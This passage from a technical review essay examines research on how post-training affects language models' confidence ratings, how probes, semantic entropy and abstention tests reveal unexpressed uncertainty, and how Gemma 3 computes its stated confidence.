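The abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", which overstates the results. GRPO slightly improved both ECE and AUROC, and DPO improved ECE while lowering AUROC by 0.021. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it did little further harm, but not what effect the original training had. None of the three versions was trained on human preferences. Confidence reliability improved markedly after SFT, but the training data included examples of judging answers, so the model may have learned something new.

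Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning can change where in a response the useful signal appears. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Before the model began to reason, they measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were and used this to predict whether it would solve the problem. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model and 0.320 for the version trained with reinforcement learning. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that concentrated probabilities had become a sign of failure. They still carried information about whether the model would succeed, and reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680.

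Once the model trained with reinforcement learning had finished its solutions, higher confidence again went with higher accuracy. Li and colleagues drew many solutions to each problem and took a vote. Restricting the vote to the 10 per cent of solutions with the highest token confidence raised this model's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, but lowered that of an SFT version from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent. A researcher who measured confidence only before the reasoning would have badly misjudged the model trained with reinforcement learning.

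The strongest sign that tuning removes uncertainty comes from Huang and colleagues, who report that variation in meaning among repeated answers identified errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, close to chance, in tuned ones. If this result holds, sampling agreement cannot reveal unexpressed uncertainty in the tuned models. But they describe the repeated sampling only for near-certain errors. If the comparison was limited to near-certain answers, some of the drop follows from the selection, because such answers vary little whether they are right or wrong. Over wider ranges of answers, probabilities from tuned models have identified errors much better, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 for the five models Xie and colleagues tested and similar values for the three Cacioli tested. Post-training has clearly sharpened output probabilities, but in these models they still carry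 a good deal of information about which answers are wrong.

### Tuned models that could report what base models could not

Post-training can also help a model express uncertainty. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 12 models ordinary questions and questions with no answer, such as the capital of an invented country, and requested confidence ratings from 0 to 10. The Llama 2 base models could not use the range of the scale, whereas the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave graded ratings, though these were not very well calibrated.

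The base models had internal uncertainty. Their next-token entropy varied more than that of the chat models, and it changed more between answerable and unanswerable questions. They did not express this uncertainty because nobody had trained them to respond to a request for a rating. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning may have harmed the calibration of the probabilities and improved that of the stated ratings, which matches what Tian and colleagues found in the same year.

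Refusals followed a similar pattern.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable questions | Refusals, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32.9% | 10.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 53.8% | 17.5% |

The base models refused about as often whether or not the question had an answer, while the tuned models refused more often when it had none. Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained only on example replies, did at least as well as the chat model, which was also trained with RLHF. The ability to decline unanswerable questions may therefore come mostly from instruction tuning, with preference training adding little.

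These questions are an easy test of uncertainty, because a model can notice an invented word without having any sense of which of its ordinary answers are wrong. The rating prompt also told the models not to answer the question, so the figures measure how answerable the question seemed, not how likely a particular answer was to be correct. Still, the results make it hard to claim that post-training only reduces what a model can express. It seems to give the model a way to report uncertainty and then bias its ratings upwards.

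### Why base models make a poor baseline

Comparing the confidence ratings of base models and their tuned versions on the same questions doesn't reliably show what tuning changed, because base models often give no rating or use only the ends of the scale. After the word "Confidence:", a base model predicts what would come next in a document of that kind, which might be a number, a new question or a line of a form.

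Researchers can add worked examples to the prompt to show where a number should go, but the examples influence the numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues left them out after noticing that they affected the pattern of scores. Dropping replies without a rating causes another problem, since the remaining questions may be easier than those removed. Missing or unvarying ratings reveal as little about a base model's uncertainty as repeated ratings of 95 do about a tuned model's.

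Ratings that look usable can mislead too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got percentages from all six of their base models, and in every case these had a lower ECE than the percentages from the tuned version, with averages of 0.393 and 0.608. This doesn't show that the base models' ratings tracked accuracy better, because random ratings would have scored at least as well as theirs. Since one option in four is right, random figures spread evenly between 0 and 100 would have an ECE of 0.31 and a Brier score of 0.33, while the base models averaged 0.39 and 0.34. The tuned models scored worse because they gave every option a high rating, including the wrong ones.

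Llama 3.1 70B is the exception, the only pair whose base model clearly gave meaningful percentages. The base version's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.173 and a Brier score of 0.141, much better than random figures would achieve. Post-training more than doubled the ECE, to 0.414, and raised the Brier score to 0.250. However, the split of the Brier score described earlier shows that the tuned ratings could still separate right options from wrong ones. Reliability can never be less than the square of ECE, here 0.171, and base-rate uncertainty is 0.188 when a quarter of the options are right. Resolution must therefore be at least about 0.171 + 0.188 − 0.250 = 0.109, out of a possible 0.188. For the other five tuned models, the same calculation gives a minimum close to zero, so it doesn't settle whether their ratings were informative.

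A better baseline is a model that can already give graded ratings but has not yet had preference training. Leng and colleagues used SFT checkpoints this way, and their results are the most direct evidence that preference training raises stated confidence. Other researchers avoid asking the base model for a rating, for example by finding a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations) in the base model and applying it to the tuned one.

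In April 2026, *Wired for Overconfidence* still listed a comparison of pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints as a next step for explaining inflated confidence ratings. A good comparison would use a fixed set of answers, ask every checkpoint that can follow the request to rate its confidence in them, and record both the stated rating and the probability of each possible rating. If preference training only hides uncertainty, the most likely rating should rise to 95 while the probability-weighted average keeps its AUROC. If that AUROC falls, the rating probabilities have lost some of the information about which answers are correct, and a probe on the same checkpoints could test whether that information is still present elsewhere in the model.

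## Can uncertainty be found in a model that does not state it?

A model that states a confidence of 95 for nearly every answer may still contain information about which answers are wrong. Researchers look for that information in the model's activations, in its answers to the same question asked many times, and in its choices when a wrong answer loses points. Finding it is evidence that the model does have some uncertainty, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the result.

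### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe to predict correctness, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records its activations at one layer and labels each answer right or wrong. The model's own weights stay fixed. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations for one answer, the usual probe is a logistic regression,

$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

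and training looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ that best fit the labels.

A good fit on the training questions means little. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 activations per layer at each token, and a linear probe with 4,000 weights can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on questions left out of training. All of a model's answers to one question must go on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by identifying the question. Choosing the best layer requires a third set of questions, because trying 30 layers and reporting the best test score would overstate the probe's accuracy.

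Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes this way on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 60 per cent of the questions for training and 40 per cent for testing. Each model rated its confidence before and after answering, and Kale trained probes at both points. The table shows how the best probes differed from stated confidence on the test questions. Negative ECE differences and positive AUROC differences favour the probe.

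| Measure | Facts | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before answering | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| ECE, after answering | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| AUROC, before answering | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| AUROC, after answering | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.15 |

The gains in ECE come partly from the probe's training on labelled answers, which reflect how often the model is right on such questions. Stated confidence was not adjusted using these labels, and Platt scaling with them would probably have lowered its ECE too. The gains in AUROC are better evidence of information missing from the stated confidence, because a correction that keeps the order of the ratings cannot raise AUROC.

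Even so, the probes were far from perfect, with average AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 before the model answered and 0.67 to 0.76 afterwards. The difference matters because a probe applied before the answer can use only information about the question and whatever the model has already computed about its answer.

### A forecaster that ranks well but aims too high

A probe can improve calibration without getting any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. Its rewards were based on checkable outcomes, so the study does not test RLHF. The model reads news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained a probe on activations from the middle of the network, late in the reasoning,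 to predict whether the forecast would be right.

| Measure, on 3,020 test forecasts | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |

The stated probabilities were too high at the top of the scale. Forecasts the model put at 93 per cent came true 70 per cent of the time, and those it put at 75 per cent came true 44 per cent of the time. But the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, so for this model the paper's title is true of the level of confidence but not of the ranking. The equal AUROCs don't prove that the probe and the stated probabilities contain the same information, since the two could rank different forecasts well.

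For two general-purpose models, however, probes did better than stated probability. The probes had AUROCs of 0.768 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for stated probability. Some of the reasoning already contained an answer or a probability, which the probes could have picked up. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's gain in AUROC over stated probability was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero. GLM-4.5-Air is therefore the clearer case of activations separating right forecasts from wrong ones better than stated probabilities did.

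It is less clear what these probes detect. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30 per cent of the time when they did not. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the articles point to an obvious answer, without assessing the forecast. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. That result fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the model settled on its forecast early. A 32-billion-parameter version, forced to answer without reasoning, gave its usual answer on 67 per cent of the test questions.

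### A word count that matches the probe

Ghosh and colleagues directly measured how much a probe gains over the question's wording. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one of them a base model, on six tiers of 500 questions each. Three tiers test factual recall (popular topics, obscure topics and the hard questions of SimpleQA), and three test reasoning (school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics). They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before seeing the results.

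The researchers trained probes at 21 depths to predict, from the model's state at the end of the prompt, whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning more than is typical for that model and tier. They defined the onset as the first depth at which AUROC reached 0.65 and remained at least that high at the next depth. On average, the onset came 7 per cent of the way through the network for retrieval and 28 per cent for reasoning. The original test used five depths and gave only marginal support for a difference (p = 0.052). The 21-depth test gave stronger support (p = 0.004), but the researchers designed it after seeing the first results.

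The early signal may reflect only the question's wording, rather than the models noticing that they don't know a fact. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier using only word counts from the question, with rare words weighted more heavily. At the onset layer, the probe failed to beat this classifier in 9 of the 11 retrieval cells, where a cell is one model on one tier. For the tuned 7-billion-parameter model on obscure topics, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.788 and the probe 0.697.

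The warning is weaker for deeper layers. At its best layer, the probe outperformed the word count in all 11 retrieval cells, by 0.07 on average. Some of this advantage comes from selection, because the researchers kept only cells in which some layer beat the word count, and taking the best of 21 scores inflates the result. The evidence from school arithmetic is more convincing, because the word count had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.63, while the probes had 0.66 to 0.72 at onsets 30 to 60 per cent of the way through the network. The wording of an arithmetic problem predicts little about disagreement, so those probes must have detected something the model had computed.

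### Difficulty without doubt

A probe trained on correctness can go wrong in the same way, by learning which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and gets 450 right, then answers 500 hard ones and gets 100 right. A classifier that can tell only whether a question is easy or hard gives one score to each kind. There are 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 450 × 400 = 180,000 of them, and 450 × 50 + 100 × 400 = 62,500 are ties, so

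$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{180{,}000 + 31{,}250}{247{,}500} \approx 0.85$$

Among the hard questions alone, however, the AUROC is 0.5, so the classifier is no better than chance at telling the 100 right answers from the wrong ones.

Models represent how difficult a question is. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can read difficulty from activations, and that this signal is more than a by-product of how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities. It is less clear whether a probe for correctness detects anything beyond difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three categories of question, on which accuracy was 62, 33 and 20 per cent. A probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline that used the prompt alone, a difference within the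 noise, and did 2.5 points worse than that baseline on the obscure questions. The paper points out that a model's activations must contain its decision whether to refuse, because the model makes that decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

Difficulty is a good reason for doubt, so a probe that detects it has found uncertainty by the purely informational definition discussed earlier. But the model itself may not connect what the probe detects with the risk of error. The activations might represent only that a question concerns a minor footballer, while the probe learns from the labels that the model usually gets such questions wrong. The one-year margin was a similar case, in which Claude Haiku 3 had the information in its input but its confidence did not reflect it.

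### Controls that narrow down the result

Probes should at least be compared with a baseline that uses only the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from the early part of a response in a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Adding activations to a baseline that included six features of the question raised AUROC by only about 0.05. Baselines should also account for features of the response. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored lower than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

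Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe is fitting noise. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance on held-out questions, something is wrong with the test. This control cannot rule out that the probe is detecting question difficulty, because shuffling also removes the link between the labels and difficulty. It can also miss cases where the model's output leaks into the recorded activations. An early version of the software used by Ghosh and colleagues had such a leak, because it kept recording after the model had begun to write its answer. They fixed the error and added an automatic check for it.

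Testing a probe on a new domain helps show whether it detects uncertainty or only recognises topics the model often gets wrong. Learning that questions about minor footballers go badly would not help a probe on algebra problems. Kale's predictors, which estimate the after-answer probe's output from activations recorded before the answer, transferred fairly well between question sets of the same kind but much worse from facts to mathematics. This suggests that they relied at least partly on features of the domain. The poor transfer does not prove it, though, since a model might represent doubt about a date differently from doubt about a calculation.

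Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used 73 held-out pairs of such answers, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.74. Token probabilities and question features picked the right answer in 52 per cent of pairs, close to chance. The sample is small, and the interval for the AUROC runs from 0.64 to 0.83. Researchers could run this comparison on any model that sometimes changes its answer.

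None of these controls shows that the model uses the signal. To test this, researchers intervene on the activations and see whether behaviour changes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option that let it pass. They took the average activations on questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over passing, and subtracted the average on questions where it favoured one only weakly. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations to steer it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to steer it towards low confidence. The model passed on 66.5 per cent of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest towards high confidence.

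The vector clearly affects the choice, but it may not be a pure measure of confidence. The researchers selected the questions used to derive it partly by how likely the model was to pass, so it could also reflect a general inclination to pass. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67 per cent of the effect to changes in confidence, but they count the probability of choosing the fifth option as part of confidence, and that probability is almost the same thing as the behaviour it is meant to explain.

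### Asking the same question many times

Sampling agreement needs no probe and no labels. Once the sampled answers are grouped by meaning, with a share $p_k$ in group $k$, their spread is the semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten answers of "Chicago" give an entropy of 0, while seven of "Chicago" and three of "St. Louis" give 0.61. If the model states 95 per cent every time, the second result is good evidence of unexpressed uncertainty, because the model gives substantial probability to another answer and its stated confidence does not reflect this. The spread doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is wrong, because an ambiguous question or one with several good answers also produces it.

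In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, sampling agreement was the most informative of the three measures, with about twice the resolution of stated confidence and about a quarter more than the probe. The probe was unlikely to do better than sampling agreement, because it predicted the disagreement from the question, before any answers were sampled.

Ghosh and colleagues also counted the cases in which stated confidence was high and agreement low, which is roughly what unexpressed uncertainty would look like. They found 9, compared with 90 in which confidence was low and agreement high. These counts are weak evidence of how common unexpressed uncertainty is, because the researchers had first calibrated the stated confidence. That left it below 0.5 in nearly every cell, so almost no answer could qualify as highly confident. When they measured the size of the mismatch instead of using a cut-off,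 the average was about zero.

A model might express doubt using words that don't mean what we mean by them, such as "perhaps" whenever its answers would agree 80 per cent of the time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the sampling agreement of the sentences that contained it. Agreement for single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different phrases were close together, and each phrase's average varied across sets of questions.

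Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. So even if readers interpret hedges the way a model uses them, its choice of hedge conveys only a little of the variation in agreement.

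### Errors that repeat

Sampling shows only alternatives the model is reasonably likely to produce. If a common misconception has a probability of 0.98, ten samples will all repeat it about 82 per cent of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports in its summary that semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. In a self-consistent error, all the samples agree on the wrong answer, so entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Such an error can at best tie with a right answer, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. More samples would help only if they eventually produced a different answer.

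Such errors are not rare. The same paper cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the hard science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. It also argues that reasoning makes errors more consistent. If so, checking whether answers agree would be a less reliable way to detect errors in the reasoning models now in wide use.

High agreement between samples therefore does not show that a model has no uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared the methods on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed around common misconceptions. Semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes had 0.77 to 0.92. The activations may contain uncertainty that does not appear in the samples. But the probes were trained on labels and could have learned to recognise popular myths, which is another form of the difficulty problem. Comparing right and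 wrong answers to the same question would not rule this out on TruthfulQA, because the wrong answer is usually the myth.

### Passing when errors cost points

Choices with stakes test whether doubt affects what a model does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and a pass scores nothing. A model with probability $c$ of being right expects $c - \lambda(1-c)$ points from answering, so it should answer only if

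$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 67 per cent with a penalty of 2, 91 per cent with a penalty of 10, and 99 per cent with a penalty of 100.

Ghosh and colleagues used a penalty of 2. They asked for confidence in three ways and would treat it as one stable quantity only if the rank correlations between the answers were at least 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
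| Number from 0 to 100, and five verbal labels | 0.126 |
| Number from 0 to 100, and choice to answer or pass | −0.069 |
| Five verbal labels, and choice to answer or pass | 0.247 |

All three fell far short. Of the 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above, yet the models passed on 26.8 per cent of those questions, or about 3,500. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right gains 0.7 points on average, so passing contradicts the rating.

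The pass rate alone cannot show whether a model has uncertainty that its stated confidence does not reflect, because a model that passed on a random quarter of the questions would produce the same rate. The passes reveal an internal signal only if they fall mainly on questions the model would get wrong.

In other models, passes do give some information about errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* had models answer first, then decide separately whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Among the models that did not reason first, the difference was 3 to 22 percentage points.

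Much of the variation had another source, which seems to be how readily each model withholds answers in general. Those models had similar accuracy, answering between 54 and 65 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but the share of answers they withheld ranged from 9 to 72 per cent. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations recorded just after the answer predicted the later decision to keep or withhold it with an AUROC of about 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The decision was largely settled before the model was offered the choice, and it was only loosely related to whether the answer was right.

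GPT-4o also seems to leave much of the information about its uncertainty unused when it decides which questions to pass on. Kumaran and colleagues found that it got 63.7 per cent of questions right when it had to answer. When allowed to pass, it passed on 56.6 per cent, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1 per cent. They report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token probabilities. Under the simple bell-curve model from signal detection theory, if GPT-4o had passed on the same number of questions using token probability alone, it would have got about 94 per cent of the rest right. This estimate is rough, and allowing a pass also changed some answers, but a researcher who judged GPT-4o's uncertainty by its passes would have greatly underestimated it.

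### Models that almost never pass

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test called RiskEval on ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They put the scoring rule in the prompt and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence and how often they declined to answer changed little, even when the penalty made declining the best choice on most questions. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to answer also made little difference.

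The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided the scores by $1 + \lambda$ so that large penalties would not dominate the average.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices consistent with it | Score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
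| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues take the gains in the last column as confirmation that the models have useful confidence signals and do not act on them. The models clearly fail to act on their confidence, but the gains are weak evidence that it is a useful signal. A model that passed on every question would score zero, and none of the ten models would have scored above zero by following its stated confidence. GPT-5 nano would have come closest because its low ratings would have made it pass on almost every question.

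The results for school arithmetic were different. GPT-5 nano answered almost every question even at penalties of 10 or more, where its mean stated confidence of 0.81 was too low to justify answering. Its calibration figures imply that it was right about 97 per cent of the time, and it scored slightly better than it would have by following its stated confidence. Its decisions to answer may have reflected its real chances of being right better than its stated confidence did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than its verbalised confidence does.

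A model that is uncertain about its answer might still not abstain, for several reasons. RiskEval never gives it the confidence threshold for answering, so it has to work that out from the penalty. Training may also have given it a strong tendency to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that confidence alone doesn't determine when to abstain, because the choice also depends on the stakes.

The wording of the offer to pass can matter as much as the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues told models to pass whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the prompt they had written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B passed on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, so it seemed sure of nearly everything. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100 per cent, Gemma passed on more than 80 per cent of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and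 on every question with one of them.

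## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

Researchers have traced stated confidence most closely in Gemma 3 27B, the model whose passes depended so much on wording. They changed its activations, rather than only reading them as a probe does, and checked whether its confidence rating changed too. If changing the activations that carry information about an answer affects the rating, then some of that information reaches the confidence the model states.

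*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran et al.) compares two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, from the question and its answer. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer while generating it, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

### From the answer to the rating

The prompt contained a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. It ended with "Confidence:", so Gemma's next token began the rating. Unlike in Cacioli's trial of ten categories, the request came after the answer, and Gemma used both ends of the scale. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

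A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request for a rating that follows. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate the answer before it reached the request.

The researchers first tried steering. They took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the low group from those of the high group. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it to the activations at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

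The next experiment tested whether the activations at the line break were enough to restore a rating. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers dropped Gemma's confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none.

These results might only mean that the line break stores the answer itself, so the researchers moved activations between questions. When a highly rated answer received the line-break activations of a poorly rated answer to another question, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect. The question and the written answer stayed the same, so the moved activations carried information specific to confidence.

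Finally, they blocked particular tokens from attending to others. The first three rows of the table come from a short prompt for a digit from 0 to 9, and the rest come from the prompt with ten categories.

| What the researchers blocked | Ratings whose first token changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
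| Line break reading the answer | about 20% |
| All later tokens reading the answer's last token | 50% |
| The same, except that the line break could still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the line break could still read it | 40% |

Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had its largest effect six to eight layers earlier than blocking attention from the colon to the line break. This is consistent with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

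Kumaran and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation. The experiments show that the model does not compute the rating at the final colon by attending directly to the question and answer. But the words of the request also come after the answer and can attend to it. When only the line break could attend to the answer, between 20 and 40 per cent of ratings still changed, so some of the evaluation may well take place after the request begins. The paper's conclusion is more careful and describes cached retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one.

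In these experiments, Gemma was also reading its answer instead of writing it. Reading and writing produce the same activations only if the preceding text is the same, and this prompt first introduced a question and an answer the model had given before. An ordinary chat has no such introduction, which might itself encourage the model to judge the answer.

Because the model processes text from left to right, a calibration instruction placed after the answer cannot change the activations at the line break, only what the model does with them. An instruction placed before the question can change both. Kumaran and colleagues leave to future work whether telling a model to respond "uncertainly" changes the stored evaluation or only the final step.

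They found much the same pattern in a tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Magistral is the more relevant case for saturation, because it rated about 92 per cent of its answers "Almost certain". Swapping activations still changed its ratings, so information about the answer can affect the stated confidence even in a nearly saturated model. But swapping in high-confidence activations raised low ratings more than swapping in low-confidence activations lowered high ones. A strong default towards the top category would produce this asymmetry.

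### What token probabilities leave out

In Gemma, the stored evaluation mostly reflects something other than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The researchers summarised these probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the summaries explained 10.0 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38 per cent.

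Some of the variation that the token probabilities leave unexplained could be noise, since Gemma did not always give the same answer the same rating. When the researchers asked for ratings with the prompt arranged in two different ways, one set of ratings explained 40 per cent of the variation in the other. This is four times what the token probabilities explain, so most of the repeatable part of the rating comes from something other than those probabilities. Steering the activations from which Gemma produced the first token of its answer had no effect on the rating.

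Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The rating contains a lot of information that the token probabilities don't, but it was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

In the same study, probes could predict the upcoming rating from activations at several positions where steering had no effect, including the token after the line break. A probe's success at a given position therefore doesn't show that the information there affects the confidence the model reports.

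### Confidence as commitment

Part of what stated confidence adds to token probability may be the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probability at identifying right answers in all four models they tested. But it still helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability.

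Kumaran, this time as sole author, examined the idea directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026). This is the study described earlier in which models first answered and then decided whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The models rated their confidence before they knew that they would face this decision. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

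$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{withholding}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

where the first term measures how well low confidence predicts withholding. Across four models that did not reason first and two sets of questions, the median gap was 0.13 for ratings in ten categories and 0.02 for calibrated token probability. The ratings had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. Four reasoning models showed the same kind of gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

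A positive gap alone doesn't show that the rating measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it would rate below 70 and gives the rest. Its ratings would then predict withholding perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they were only a rough estimate of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.7.

To deal with this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted withholding (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability everything that the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and withholding (0.63).

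Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor withholding. That holds if the noise arises when the model states the rating. But a model might misjudge an answer in the same way when rating it and when deciding whether to withhold it, for example by trusting any answer that contains a familiar name. Its misjudgement would then predict withholding but not correctness, as in the data. It is hard to say whether such a model is reporting a commitment or repeating a mistake about its chances of being correct. In both cases, a stable part of the rating has little to do with whether the answer is right.

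The activations fit this account. A probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision far better than it predicted correctness. According to the study's summary, the two occupy roughly orthogonal directions in the activations, and steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often it withheld answers. A high rating can thus faithfully reflect an internal state other than the one the user asked about.

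### Does an accuracy signal fail to reach the rating?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) go further and argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but that the step that produces the rating doesn't use it.

Researchers asked a model each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They trained a linear probe to predict that fraction from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 after they grouped the questions into bins. A separate probe predicted the model's rating of how likely it was to solve the problem, which it gave without solving it. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the vectors were almost at right angles.

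The accuracy probe uses activations from before the answer, so it gives all 50 answers to a question the same score and may detect only question difficulty. Averaging within bins also tends to raise a correlation. The probe explained at most 55 per cent of the variation on test questions, and a more restricted analysis in the appendix explained less than a third.

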